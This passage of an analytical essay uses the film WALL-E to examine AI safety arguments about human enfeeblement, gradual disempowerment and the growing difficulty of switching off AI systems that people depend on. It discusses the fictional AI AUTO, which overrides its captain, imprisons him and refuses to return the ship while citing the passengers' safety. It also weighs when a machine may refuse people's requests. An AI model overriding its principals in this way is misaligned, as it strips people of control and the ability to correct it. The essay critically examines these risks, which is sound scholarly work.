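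People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, or use culture to protect their place in both the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard, because pressure in one area spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. AI may also give states far more influence over what their citizens believe and do. Officials and managers who resist would lose their positions to others who do not.

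One objection is that some groups keep their influence without working, as pensioners do in many democracies because politicians want their votes. But the officials who pay the pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, machines would have taken over many of those officials' jobs too. It is hard to say how well a vote would protect people by then, since no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its citizens. Still, the example of pensioners suggests that laws made while people have bargaining power could last for some time after they lose it.

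Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment can make each other worse, because people without a role have less reason to learn, and people who have stopped learning are easier to replace. But a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If Russell's cultural movement succeeded completely, people could be as disciplined as the Spartans and still have no say in anything. Machines that always deferred to people could leave them in charge but helpless, which was roughly the Captain's position until he asked to go home.

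### A switch that nobody can afford to use

People who could still overrule their machines might no longer dare to. Critch and Krueger wrote in ARCHES (2020) that turning off a faulty system works for simple machines but may be politically impossible for one on which, say, food distribution depends. Sienicki and Sienicki develop this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), arguing that an organisation may keep the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

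Suppose a city's ambulance service uses an AI system to send out its crews. While the old dispatchers are still on staff, switching the system off for a month would cost the city 1 million. Once they have left, it would cost 50 million, because the city would have to train replacements and ambulances would arrive late in the meantime. A sensible city will switch the system off only if its faults cost more than that. So after the dispatchers leave, the city has the same right to switch the system off, but it would put up with faults costing up to 50 million a month instead of 1 million.

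Authority is only one of six factors that Sienicki and Sienicki list as affecting whether people can step in. People must also be able to find the process causing harm, see what it is doing and isolate it. The other two factors are how much depends on the system and whether there is an independent fallback. They do not think that dependence makes control impossible. Backup systems, people who keep their expertise, and rehearsed changeover procedures can make it easier to switch a system off. They argue that what matters is whether people can take a task back in practice.

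This links know-how with control more convincingly than Hendrycks and Mazeika's sentence about *WALL-E*. People who have forgotten how to do a job still have the right to take it back from a machine, but that right is harder for them to use. On the Axiom, the independent fallback was the holo-detector, which could still plot a course for Earth.

Sienicki and Sienicki also define permanent disempowerment in a way that nearly fits the passengers. Humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, though people may survive and prosper, and has no realistic way to regain it. The two authors point out that even a long period without recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible. An observer who had watched the Axiom for 699 years could easily have mistaken its passengers' condition for a permanent one.

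### "Terminator or WALL-E"

On 4 December 2026, the Mexican magazine *Siempre!* published *Sabías que debatimos qué futuro nos espera con la inteligencia artificial*, in which Reyes (2026) describes two possible futures, "Terminator" and "Wall-E". He compares the *Terminator* films, in which machines become conscious and try to exterminate humanity, with George Orwell's novels, in which power crushes people through pain and surveillance. He compares *WALL-E* with the world of Aldous Huxley, where people happily give up their will in return for comfort. He calls this voluntary infantilisation and fears that bodies, curiosity and human ties will waste away. Each time someone accepts an automatic recommendation without thinking, he writes, they take a small step towards the floating chair.

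The contrast is memorable and helps counter the assumption that AI can do harm only by attacking people. But it oversimplifies even the film, in which AUTO electrocutes WALL-E and imprisons the Captain as soon as comfort fails to stop them from resisting. Reyes says the real question is whether people will be able to say no when robots offer to do everything for them. That question fits the problem of convenience, but it doesn't help with the competition Hendrycks describes, where a firm that says no goes out of business, or with gradual disempowerment, which can happen without asking most people for their consent.

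Other journalists use the film more loosely. In The Star's *Big Smile, No Teeth* (2025), a columnist who admits to relying heavily on AI worries that people are losing the ability to think for themselves and make things from scratch. A 2026 GeekWire opinion piece describes an AI-supercharged "WALL-E economy" and welcomes "friction-maxxing", a fashion for refusing convenience as an end in itself. The piece takes as its model the robot WALL-E, who imagines a better world than the one he was built to clean.

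People still discuss killer machines. In September 2026, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, a segment for the American broadcaster NPR, discussed the long history of murderous AI in film and how much more real it now felt. A month later, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment as possibly the hardest such scenario to stop. The headline implies that its readers did not know the idea, eighteen years after *WALL-E* came out.

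*WALL-E* is arguably the standard image of enfeeblement, but only in the sense that writers who want a film for it usually choose this one. Fewer of these writers are independent of one another than it seems. Three of the safety texts from 2020 to 2025 discussed above briefly compare people's future with the film. Hendrycks contributed to two of them, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites his work repeatedly.

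The wider fear that people will gradually lose control of their civilisation has no standard image. Kulveit and colleagues make their central argument without referring to a film. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains the same argument with Huxley's *Brave New World* and a "human zoo", where elections may still take place but governments can't really change anything. A zoo is probably the better comparison here, because an animal can be perfectly healthy and still have no say in how the keepers run it.

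## Does the film show what these writers say it shows?

Russell wrote that people who let machines run their civilisation would become passengers on a cruise ship "exactly as envisaged in the film WALL-E". The Axiom's passengers do resemble the people he had in mind, but they lost control of their ship before they lost their abilities. In Russell's argument, people lose their abilities first. The passengers also regain control at the end of the film.

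### Which came first?

In the enfeeblement argument, people who live in comfort lose abilities, and then lose control as a result. This can happen without anyone giving an order or wishing anyone harm.

According to IMDb's dates, the Axiom left in 2105 for a five-year cruise, and the secret order against returning came in 2110, when the passengers should have been getting ready to go home. They had grown up on Earth, most had presumably worked there, and the earliest captains' portraits show ordinary men. The head of Buy n Large took the decision away from people who could still make it, and some 25 generations of decline followed. The 2023 survey by Hendrycks and his colleagues compares the film to a future that people reach without a violent coup. The 2110 order involved no violence, but it was still a coup, because the head of Buy n Large told the autopilots to take control of everything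 and didn't tell the captains.

Meinel's *Space*, a study of the film as a frontier story, orders the causes more as Russell would. Meinel draws on the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who argued in 1893 that hard life on the American frontier had turned European settlers into self-reliant democrats. In Meinel's reading, people handed over their work so they could consume without effort, became completely dependent on technology, and thereby lost their political sovereignty. If so, they may have lost control on Earth, before the ship left. The screenplay supports part of this, since Buy n Large already ran the shops, banks and trains. But nothing in it suggests that the company's customers had forgotten how to do anything, and people can lose their say to a monopoly while they are still good at their jobs. Meinel takes the step from idleness to lost sovereignty from Turner, and no scene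 in the film shows it.

A good defense of Russell is that, although a secret order explains why the cruise did not end in 2110, nobody seems to have objected in the 695 years that followed. Even when the Captain announces the 700th anniversary of the five-year cruise, he never wonders why the ship is so late. AUTO's off switch was on its column the whole time. On this account, the order took control away from people, and weakness kept them from noticing or taking it back.

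The reply is partly right, but weakness isn't needed to explain why the first few generations stayed in space. Their captains probably believed that the ship would go home when a probe found a plant, and that no probe ever had. A fit, well-read captain in 2150 would have had little more cause for suspicion than a lazy one in 2800. And the captain who rebels is the least fit in the row of portraits, yet he demands to hear the secret and objects as soon as he does. Unlike his predecessors, he had the recording and a living plant.

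The order A113 stops the passengers from going home, and their weakness may explain why it stopped them for so long. Without the order, AUTO would have handed over the plant, the holo-detector would have set the course, and the passengers would have landed just as helpless as they do in the film. If the order had stood but the passengers had kept their skills, somebody would sooner or later have wanted to steer the ship, and would probably have found the switch within decades. Enfeeblement therefore matters to the story, but less than the writers who cite the film suppose.

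The portraits complicate this a little, because AUTO stands closer to the captain's shoulder in each generation, as if its power had grown while the captains' shrank. That is much nearer to Russell's version. But the order had already given AUTO full control in 2110. The portraits and the order are consistent if AUTO had the power from the start and each captain let it run a little more of the ship.

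### What the Captain learns in a day

The Captain regains a surprising amount of ability in a day, although Russell thinks such a loss would be very hard to reverse. He wakes after noon unable to open a book, and by late evening he has looked up soil, the sea, farms and dancing. Tor.com's *Wall-E* (2012), an essay on art in the film, calls the move from soil to hoedowns a natural progression by the film's logic, in which art helps lift people above mere survival. The Captain also puts what he learns to practical use. Because he has seen pictures of Earth, he can tell from EVE's recordings that something has gone wrong there, and he remembers to water the plant when it wilts.

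Locked in his cabin, the captain then slides under the console, pulls off a panel and joins two wires so that he appears on every screen in the ship. He tells WALL-E and EVE where to bring the plant. To lure AUTO down, he projects a still picture of WALL-E holding the plant and positions himself so that he seems to be the one holding it.

Stanton wanted the Captain to seem unchallenged rather than stupid, because he thought audiences would not sympathise with a stupid man. In an earlier version, the Captain wore his hat upside down and corrected it only before confronting AUTO. If he was unchallenged, his recovery is easier to believe, because he had lacked problems to solve and now had several.

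The Captain regains his curiosity and will to act within hours, but his know-how improves much less. On Earth he is still promising the children pizza plants, and the screenplay never explains how a man who couldn't open a book can rewire a console. Running a farm or a starship is the kind of ability that Russell says each generation has to be taught, and the Captain has barely started learning it when the story ends.

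John and Mary's recovery is more convincing because it requires less of them. They have to be paying attention, but they need little training to catch a falling child. As the passengers gather on the Lido Deck, a nanny robot tries in vain to calm some frightened toddlers. Then AUTO tips the ship over. Mary sees the children slipping and shouts to John to "get ready to have some kids", and they let go of their chairs and link hands to catch them.

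None of the humans wakes up unaided. *A Labor of Love* (Gammie, 2025) treats WALL-E's love affair with EVE as the catalyst for their awakening, and WALL-E sets off both Mary's change and the Captain's evening of research. Robots also do most of the rescuing. EVE holds up a runaway monorail car above the crowd, and WALL-E props the holo-detector open with his body.

People who recover quickly once something disturbs them may still wait a very long time for the disturbance. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 each year, the odds would be about even that none came in 695 years. A loss that is easy to reverse can therefore last for centuries, and passengers who died aboard the Axiom before WALL-E arrived never saw it reversed.

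### The ending half an audience didn't believe

The screenplay closes with the Captain teaching children to plant and a field of seedlings sprouting among the towers of rubbish. But according to Stanton, half the audience at a 2007 test screening believed the humans would be unable to cope on Earth and would die out after the film ended.

Their doubt was reasonable. The settlers can hardly walk, storms still sweep the planet, and the Captain, the only person teaching them to farm, thinks pizza grows on plants. But the Axiom has landed with them, along with its reactor, its robots and what the Captain's status report calls a regenerative food buffet, so they probably wouldn't starve in the first winter. Russell would find little comfort in that, because they would still be passengers who depended on the ship to survive.

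Pixar answered the doubters with animated end credits. Time (2012) describes a series of drawings, in styles from cave paintings to Van Gogh, in which the passengers work to restore the planet. Jim Capobianco, who directed the sequence, told the website Art of the Title (2009) that its main goal was to finish the story and show that the humans "were going to be okay".

In the same interview, the animator Alexander Woo said the team began with fire, irrigation and farming and went on to trade and architecture. They stopped somewhere before the industrial revolution because they didn't want the new Earth to follow the path that had ruined the old one. They took liberties to match each step to a style of art. Irrigation, for instance, began around the 6th millennium BC, but the team drew it in the style of Greek pottery from the 5th century BC.

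The credits sequence is charming but a poor forecast, because people who arrive in a starship don't need to discover fire. The credits start with fire largely because art history starts with cave paintings. MediaCommons' *WALL-E and Utopia* points out that the settlers, unlike their ancestors, have WALL-E and EVE to help them, and must learn to be an intelligent society again along with technology. In the last drawings, the two robots walk to a tree whose roots lead down to the old boot that once held the seedling.

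The film's remedy for dependence on robots still includes robots. The credits don't show how people could live with such helpers without becoming dependent on them again. They also end before the settlers build an industry, so viewers don't learn whether another Buy n Large would follow.

### Machines, company or passengers?

Russell's argument doesn't need a villain. *WALL-E* has one, but viewers disagree about who it is.

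*The Rise and Fall of Robotic World* blames the robots' autonomy and people's reliance on them. It attributes Earth's ruin to an unnamed catastrophe and leaves out Buy n Large. It recommends measuring how far people can trust a robot before giving it autonomy, and mentions a tool that does this partly by the robot's performance. AUTO would have scored well on performance because it kept everyone fed and alive for seven centuries. The case study also says that humans take better precautions than robots to save other humans. Yet in the film a human executive finds it "easier" to leave everyone in space, and a robot holds up the monorail car.

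Meinel has a stronger case against the company. Its abandoned superstores, malls, banks and stations are as prominent on Earth as the rubbish. Aboard the Axiom, it controls everything from the goods on offer to the temperature and the cycle of day and night. It also made the political decision to abandon the planet, and Meinel concludes that it has "usurped governmental powers". Smaller details support this. An adviser addresses the chief executive as "Mr. President", and a joke press release on Pixar's promotional website for the company announced that a Wisconsin mall had become a city.

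Stanton said in his DVD commentary that he did not set out to make a film about consumerism. He needed to explain why one robot was left to clean the planet. But the explanation he chose fits the film's order of cause and effect better than enfeeblement does, because a company that already governed everyone could extend their cruise without asking them.

The corporate reading works less well for the centuries after 2110. The executive ran off in a gas mask, and the screenplay shows no later message from him or anyone else at the company and mentions no surviving managers, shareholders or rivals. Yet the ship's computer still tells shoppers that blue is the new red, and they all change colour. Meinel links this conformity to the excesses of capitalism, but nobody seems to be left to profit from it. Buy n Large set up the life aboard, and machines that nobody told to stop have kept it going.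 They are apparently still running the dead company's sales routine, much as AUTO still follows a dead man's order.

The passengers are the least to blame. Meinel writes of humanity's willingness to hand over its work, but the people who were willing lived on Earth before the launch, or booked a five-year holiday. Later generations may have had chances to refuse, but the film skips those years, so anyone who blames the passengers' laziness has to assume they had those chances.

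What would have helped depends on who was to blame. If it was the company, Buy n Large, then competition law and an elected government might have prevented the trouble. Russell's cultural movement would have helped less, because even skilful and disciplined passengers would have been under the same secret order, at least until one of them found the switch. Buy n Large's rise is closer to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to the loss of ability that worries Russell.

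### What an invented future can prove

Comparisons with the Axiom also face a more basic objection: the film is fiction, so its plot is not evidence of what comfort does to people. The screenwriters decided that 700 years of comfort would make the passengers soft and incurious, but they could have had them spend the time composing operas and swimming. Stanton tried out other futures, including one with boneless Gels and their royal family, and Pixar made the humans' survival explicit because a test audience doubted it.

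The objection can be put in terms of probability. An observation should raise someone's confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that very capable machines would enfeeble people. Pixar could have made the same film either way, so the viewer's estimate should still be 30 per cent after watching it.

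The film may well raise viewers' estimate of how likely this future is, because detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario needs five independent things to happen, each with an even chance, its overall chance is about 3 per cent.

Writers on AI safety can reply that they use the film to describe a possibility, not as data. Most readers don't already have a picture of people harmed because machines serve them well, and mentioning *WALL-E* supplies one in a few words. Judging how likely that possibility is requires other evidence.

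One way to check this reply is to remove the film from each text and see how much of the argument is left. Russell would lose a clause, and his reasoning about why people teach their children would be unaffected. Hendrycks and Mazeika would lose half a sentence. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World* would lose much more, because although it cites a study on over-reliance and human development, it takes its warning about the end of human life from what it calls the message of the film. It also treats the police robots' failure to identify WALL-E as an example of the limits of advanced security technology, but they failed because the plot required it.

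The film is incomplete even as a description of enfeeblement, because it skips the decline, which is the part the argument most needs to describe in detail. A reader can easily imagine life on the Axiom without knowing how likely people are to end up living that way.

The objection also helps Russell. Pixar chose both to make the passengers helpless and to let them recover, and neither choice is evidence of what real people would do. The Captain's evening of study therefore doesn't refute the claim that the loss would be hard to reverse. But the passengers' recovery does make *WALL-E* an odd film to cite for a cruise that never ends, and Russell's use of it would be easier to defend without the word "exactly".

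## Is the passengers' life bad if they are content?

AUTO gives the Captain only one reason for staying in space that concerns his own interests: "On the Axiom you will survive." The Captain answers, "I don't want to survive! I want to live!" He is already alive and nothing aboard threatens him, so by "live" he must mean something that seven centuries of safety have not provided.

The captain says that Earth is in trouble and that he can't go on doing nothing. He wants to be of use to something besides himself, but he doesn't say that he is unhappy. A passenger without that wish could hear the same speech and reasonably ask what was wrong with surviving in comfort.

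### The case for staying aboard

In his 2015 essay *The Humans of ‘WALL-E’ Were Probably Better Off Without Him*, Negroni comes close to taking that passenger's side. He finds the people of the Axiom polite, friendly and never spoiled. They have friends and good homes, he sees no crime or poverty, and he infers from the captains' portraits that they lived well past 100. He suspects that viewers dismiss this utopia mainly because its people aren't thin. Most people in history would have had good reason to envy it, since they faced hunger and dangerous work and often buried their children.

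Negroni also wonders whether everyone aboard shares the Captain's wish to "live", or whether one man wants to "impulse buy something he read about on the Internet". This is his best point, because nobody asks the passengers whether they want to go to Earth, though some later help to pass the plant along. When the Captain presses the button for the holo-detector, the hover chairs carry sleeping people out of their cabins, and the passengers can't stop the chairs. The planet they land on still has toxic storms.

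The essay is less convincing about how content the passengers are. During the anniversary announcement they look as bored as the Captain. One man can't name anything he would like to do. Negroni says the passengers have romantic relationships, but Mary calls every holographic date she has had a "virtual disaster". The best sign of contentment is the Captain's private relief when the plant seems to be a false alarm and life can go back to normal.

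The passengers' kindness is also mostly untested, since it is easy to be polite when nobody competes for anything and robots do all the favours. John and Mary risk their safety for the toddlers, but only after WALL-E has disturbed their routine. Before that, no passenger stopped to help John when he fell. The passengers seem to be decent people who have had little occasion to show it, and they are more comfortable than content. A fair answer therefore has to consider both the passengers in the screenplay and imaginary ones who really are happy.

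### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever makes a life good for the person living it. They disagree about what that is, but most of their answers fall into three groups.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The passengers feel little pain and a good deal of mild pleasure, with boredom in between. They also live long, which gives them more time to accumulate pleasure. A passenger who lived to 120 would need only two-thirds as much pleasure a year to match someone who lived to 80.

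That arithmetic leads to odd conclusions. Kraut (2024), in a manuscript for the Tanner Lectures, discusses an oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. He uses the name "McTaggart's thesis" for the claim that the oyster would have more wellbeing than the best human life of normal length if it lived long enough. Suppose a splendid human life yields 100 units of pleasure a year for 85 years, and the oyster gets 1 unit a year. The oyster overtakes the human after 8,500 years. Anyone who would still rather be the human must think that something besides total pleasure matters.

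On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. The Axiom is very efficient at satisfying a desire for drinks, but very bad at satisfying Mary's desire to meet a man who isn't superficial. It can do nothing for a passenger who wants "something". The verdict also depends on how we count satisfied desires. If a passenger wants ten things and gets nine, while an explorer wants a hundred and gets sixty, the passenger has the higher success rate but the explorer gets far more of what she wanted. The ship looks much better when judged by success rate because its passengers want so little.

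Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement and friendship. The passengers do poorly by this standard. Mary did not know about the pool, no passenger knows about the secret order, and the screenplay mentions nothing that any of them has made. They do have friends but mostly talk to them through a screen.

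| Account of wellbeing | The passengers in the screenplay | Passengers who were truly happy |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Little pain, mild pleasure, much boredom | A good life |
| Satisfied desires | Plenty of small wants met, some important ones not | A good life, if it doesn't matter how they came by their desires |
| A list of goods | Little knowledge or achievement, thin friendships | Still short of knowledge and achievement |

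A happy passenger could object that she has no use for achievement and ask who decided that it belongs on a list of what makes a life good. Defenders of the list usually answer with cases of deception. They say a man whose friends secretly despise him has a worse life than he thinks, even if he never finds out and enjoys every dinner with them. If that is right, wellbeing can't consist only of happiness. It is harder to show that a woman who never wanted to achieve anything is also worse off than she thinks, because nobody has deceived her about achievement.

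All three theories give grounds for thinking that the passengers in the screenplay could live better, though none implies that their lives are miserable. The film therefore doesn't force anyone to choose one of the theories. The theories disagree only about the happy passengers.

### How the Axiom differs from the experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for separating contentment from a good life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an "experience machine". In Kraut's description, it gives a detached brain any illusory experience the person chooses. A user could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while doing neither. If pleasure were all that made a life good, everybody should want to plug in permanently. Many people recoil at the idea, and Nozick concluded that they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

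A common reply is that people recoil from the machine because they are attached to the life they know. Someone who learned that she had spent her whole life in the machine might not want to leave it either. The Captain's relief at the false alarm is a small example of the same attachment.

The ship is less of an illusion than Nozick's machine. The people whom passengers talk to on video calls are real, and so is the lunch they drink from a cup. But the captains are badly deceived in believing that a plant would take them home. Nozick's users also choose their experiences, whereas the passengers were born aboard.

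The largest difference between Nozick's experience machine and the Axiom is the quality of the experiences. The machine could make its user feel like Mozart, while the ship offers the same virtual golf as the day before. A hedonist could happily enter the machine and still reject life on the ship, so disliking the passengers' life is no evidence against hedonism.

*The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the usual belief that Nozick's case refutes hedonism but not desire theories. A desire theorist can normally reply that the machine's user wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. But suppose a woman grew up inside the machine and wants only the experiences it supplies. She gets everything she wants, so it isn't obvious what a desire theorist could say is wrong with her life. The happy passengers raise the same difficulty.

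### Getting used to anything

One answer depends on where the passengers' desires came from. An adaptive preference is a liking shaped by the narrow options a person has had, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The passengers have never had a chance to walk to a shop or plant a field, so their fondness for the chair may be weak evidence of how good it is.

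Russell told 80,000 Hours that people are "extremely plastic". His examples were the clones in *Never Let Me Go*, who accept their fate, and the Incas, who he said apparently dragged thorned ropes across their tongues and found this fulfilling (historians usually associate the practice with the Maya). The clones' acceptance plainly doesn't excuse what happens to them. But the rope example shows only that outsiders may fail to understand what other people value, which is a reason to be cautious about judging life on the Axiom too.

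The clones show why contentment is weak evidence of a good life. Suppose that 90 per cent of people raised in a good way of life call themselves content, and 80 per cent of people raised in a bad one do too. An observer who thought the two equally likely, and then met a contented person, should be only 53 per cent confident that the life was good. A complaint would be stronger evidence, raising the chance that the life was bad from 50 to 67 per cent. By this reasoning, the boredom aboard the Axiom deserves more weight than the passengers' good manners.

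The passengers' contentment is weak evidence that their life is good, but this doesn't show that their life is bad. Their case also differs from that of the clones, because other people kill the clones for their organs, while nobody gains from the passengers' idleness. And nearly everyone's tastes come from the options they grew up with. A farmer's daughter who has never had a holiday, for example, gets her taste for hard work this way. A critic who calls only the passengers' tastes adaptive needs some way to distinguish them from hers.

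One test of a preference is whether a person keeps it after seeing the alternatives clearly. Mary loses interest in her screen when she first sees the pool and the stars. The Captain's wish to return to Earth is more impressive, because he still wants to go after seeing the wasteland in EVE's recordings. The other passengers have seen neither the wasteland nor a day of farm work, so nobody knows what most of them would choose.

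### The capacity to care

Rousse thinks Russell has misidentified what people stand to lose. Rousse sees the main danger of enfeeblement as people ceasing to care about anything, with the loss of knowledge and autonomy second. In a summary of his talk on the paper, he says that by "existential" risk he means the extinction of meaning in human life, not the extinction of the species.

He uses "care" to mean being involved with people and projects that matter, rather than affection. He treats it as a set of four skills that people keep only by using them.

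*Receptivity* is the ability to be struck by something before working out its use, as people are when they fall in love. Rousse thinks dating apps and online shops weaken it by arranging the options in advance. *Articulation* is the skill of turning a vague unease into words that other people can act on. His example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise and organise against something they had long endured. An AI system that writes people's arguments for them would interrupt this process.

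*Commitment under uncertainty* means devoting oneself to a person or project without knowing whether it will work out or how one's own concerns will change. A system that always recommends the best option gives its users little practice at this. *Coordination* means making requests and promises, repairing what goes wrong and holding each other to account. People may lose the habit if software handles all their scheduling and messages.

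Rousse does not discuss WALL-E, but the film has a scene for each skill. Mary stares at the stars. The passenger who wants "something" can't articulate what it is. The Captain commits himself to Earth because of one wilting plant, and the crowd coordinates to get that plant to the holo-detector. These scenes also suggest that the capacity to care had gone unused aboard the Axiom but had not disappeared.

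Rousse's account helps us judge the passengers' contentment. Russell's machines are supposed to learn what people prefer and help them get it. Rousse replies that people form their values by caring about things, putting them into words and acting on them together, so the values aren't already there for a machine to discover. A machine that studied people who cared about very little might predict their preferences perfectly, and it would learn to serve them lunch in a cup. Rousse therefore wants designers to move "from catering to caring", by building systems that help people work out what matters to them as well as fetching what they ask for.

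One weakness of Rousse's theory is that care, as he admits, is morally neutral. Members of a drug cartel care about their work as much as doctors do, so by his measure a gangster is less enfeebled than John. He adds that ethical care must respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination, but then caring is at most one part of a good life.

Rousse also presents no measurements showing that AI erodes these skills, and almost any convenience removes some occasion to use them. A dishwasher spares a couple from negotiating every day over who washes up, and they may spend the time on something they care about more. To be useful, the theory has to specify which occasions matter. Rousse suggests that designers ask, for example, whether a system supports or replaces a user's own effort to say what she means, but a busy user may reasonably want some of that effort replaced.

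### Care and the right to say no

Rousse develops part of this from Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, an essay on what AI researchers can learn from caregiving. Christian traces how researchers have tried to get machines to do what people want. They first wrote down a goal as a score to maximise, then had machines infer the goal by watching people, and later had them learn from people's choices between two results. He thinks each step brings the machine closer to being a carer but still leaves it some way short.

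Christian finds this kind of care lacking because true care must include "empowering people to care for each other, and also to no longer need care". The Axiom's stewards do the opposite when John falls, hiding him from the people who might have helped. Christian's own examples are Forster's Machine and Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950), in which an automated house ties the children's shoes. The father takes away the machine that paints pictures, so that his son will learn to paint, but the boy says he only wants to "look and listen and smell".

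Christian points out that children as young as 18 months will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. He suggests that helping others is itself a need, and one of the few that such machines can't meet. The passengers have no one to help because the Axiom already looks after everybody perfectly. This is a better objection to the ship than the complaint that its passengers are lazy.

But a carer who aims at more than people's immediate wants will sometimes have to refuse what they ask for, and is then open to the charge of paternalism. Christian lists four possible grounds for refusing but doesn't choose between them. AUTO's refusal to return to Earth is a good test of each.

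A carer may have goals that conflict with those of the person it cares for. A parent does not want a child to get an electric shock, whatever the child wants. AUTO also has a goal of its own, which explains its refusal but does not make it care about the passengers.

A carer may instead argue that the person will be grateful later. Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit their circumstances, undermine this argument. Children will probably be grateful for the choice they grow up with, whether the ship keeps them aboard or the Captain takes them to Earth, so their gratitude doesn't show which choice was better.

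The carer may also claim to know what is objectively good for the person. This is the most dangerous justification for overruling someone, because AUTO can use it too when it says, "On the Axiom, you will survive." A rule that let machines overrule people to make their lives more meaningful would also let a machine overrule them to keep them safe.

The last possible ground for interfering is the person's own higher purposes. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes, for example, may welcome a friend who hides them. This ground is the easiest to defend with adults because it holds them to their own standard, but it doesn't justify a machine interfering with a happy passenger who has no such purpose.

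Rousse's proposal is less open to the charge of paternalism than a machine that refuses to help, since he mostly wants AI to support people's efforts. Even so, a woman who asks for a letter and gets a series of questions about what she means may find them patronising, and she should be able to turn them off. Mary's decision to turn off John's screen without asking him is a reasonable limit for interference. She briefly overrides his choice to show him something he didn't know about, and he can turn the screen back on.

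### When nothing needs doing

The Captain finds a purpose because Earth is in trouble. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if no such trouble remained. He imagines a "solved world" with technology so good that human effort has no practical use, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". People there could also reshape human nature as they liked.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were what Bostrom calls "shallow", meaning that they still had problems but handled them better. The Axiom still has problems too, since its passengers have a ruined planet to restore and a 700-year-old order to question. They lack purpose partly because somebody hid the job of restoring the planet from them. The Captain's answer to AUTO is therefore a good one on the Axiom, but it would not help people in a solved world, where there would be no wilting plant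 to save.

According to The Independent, Bostrom proposes "five rings of defence" against futility. With better minds, people could have new kinds of experience and appreciate nature or quantum physics more deeply. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as climbers do when they climb Everest without any practical need to.

Life on the Axiom includes some feeble invented goals, such as the Captain's morning announcements and the passengers' virtual golf. Both are easy, and hardly anybody cares how they turn out. Climbing Everest is also an invented goal, but it is hard, and other climbers know what it took. So the boredom aboard shows that easy invented goals do little for people, not that all invented goals must fail.

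Agatonović (2025), in a reply to the book, points out that work has traditionally been a means of human self-realisation. A demanding hobby can provide some of that, including the skill and the pride, but it can't so easily provide the knowledge that other people depend on the result, which the Captain seems to be asking for.

The "sociocultural entanglement" defence comes closest to supplying it. This defence covers acts whose value depends on who does them, and The Independent gives the examples of caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand. If Mary knits John a scarf, part of its value is that she made it, so a machine could not replace it even by knitting a better one.

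Raising children is the hardest case, though it seems the natural one. Bostrom thinks it quite conceivable that in a technologically mature world parents would be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did the parenting themselves, because machines would do it better. Christian could reply that a child also needs to care for somebody and to be cared for by people in return. If that need is large enough, the parents are not harming the child. Otherwise, they have to decide how much of the child's good they may give up to keep a purpose of their own.

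## Do people lose abilities when machines do the work?

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades, which makes them the closest tested counterpart to the Axiom's captains. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and switched off the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, almost three-quarters of them in planes with a computer that handles the navigation.

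### What pilots forget

The pilots could still fly by hand, though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off. When the pilots flew the arrival that way, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned altitude on five. With the autopilot on, they missed the altitude once. The difference between the two conditions was not significant.

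The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the navigation computer and had them use older radio beacons, which all of them had trained on but none still practised with. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

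Casner and colleagues also broke some instruments and secretly disabled the system that warns of such faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, yet 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading false, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times. These pilots' manual skills had held up better than their judgement, whereas the film shows decline mostly through weak bodies.

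A 1971 experiment had found a similar pattern in people who stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but got worse at recalling procedures and doing mental calculations. The 747 pilots were still flying, averaging 623 hours in the previous year, but watching a computer navigate does not seem to have kept up their own navigation skills.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds had wandered from the flight 20 per cent of the time with the navigation computer on and 5 per cent with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in errors between pilots. Perhaps they lost the skill because they had stopped following the computer's work, but absent-minded pilots might have made more errors anyway, and 16 people are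 too few to tell which explanation is right.

The study also lacks a baseline, since nobody had tested the same pilots before they started using the automation. Three of the 16 did not report much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so they may have made some of their errors because they never learned the skills properly.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on doctors and AI, distinguishes these possibilities using terms it credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling means losing an ability. Never-skilling means failing to acquire one because a machine does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning the machine's mistakes. A person may also keep a skill but choose not to use it, because they expect the machine to catch what they miss or see no reason to make the effort.

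Deskilling, never-skilling and disuse can all produce the same low score on a test. Researchers need an earlier score from the same person to detect deskilling, and a similar group that learned without the machine to detect never-skilling. An unused skill should come back once people have a reason to use it, as John's interest in the pool did when Mary turned off his screen.

### Looking for polyps without help

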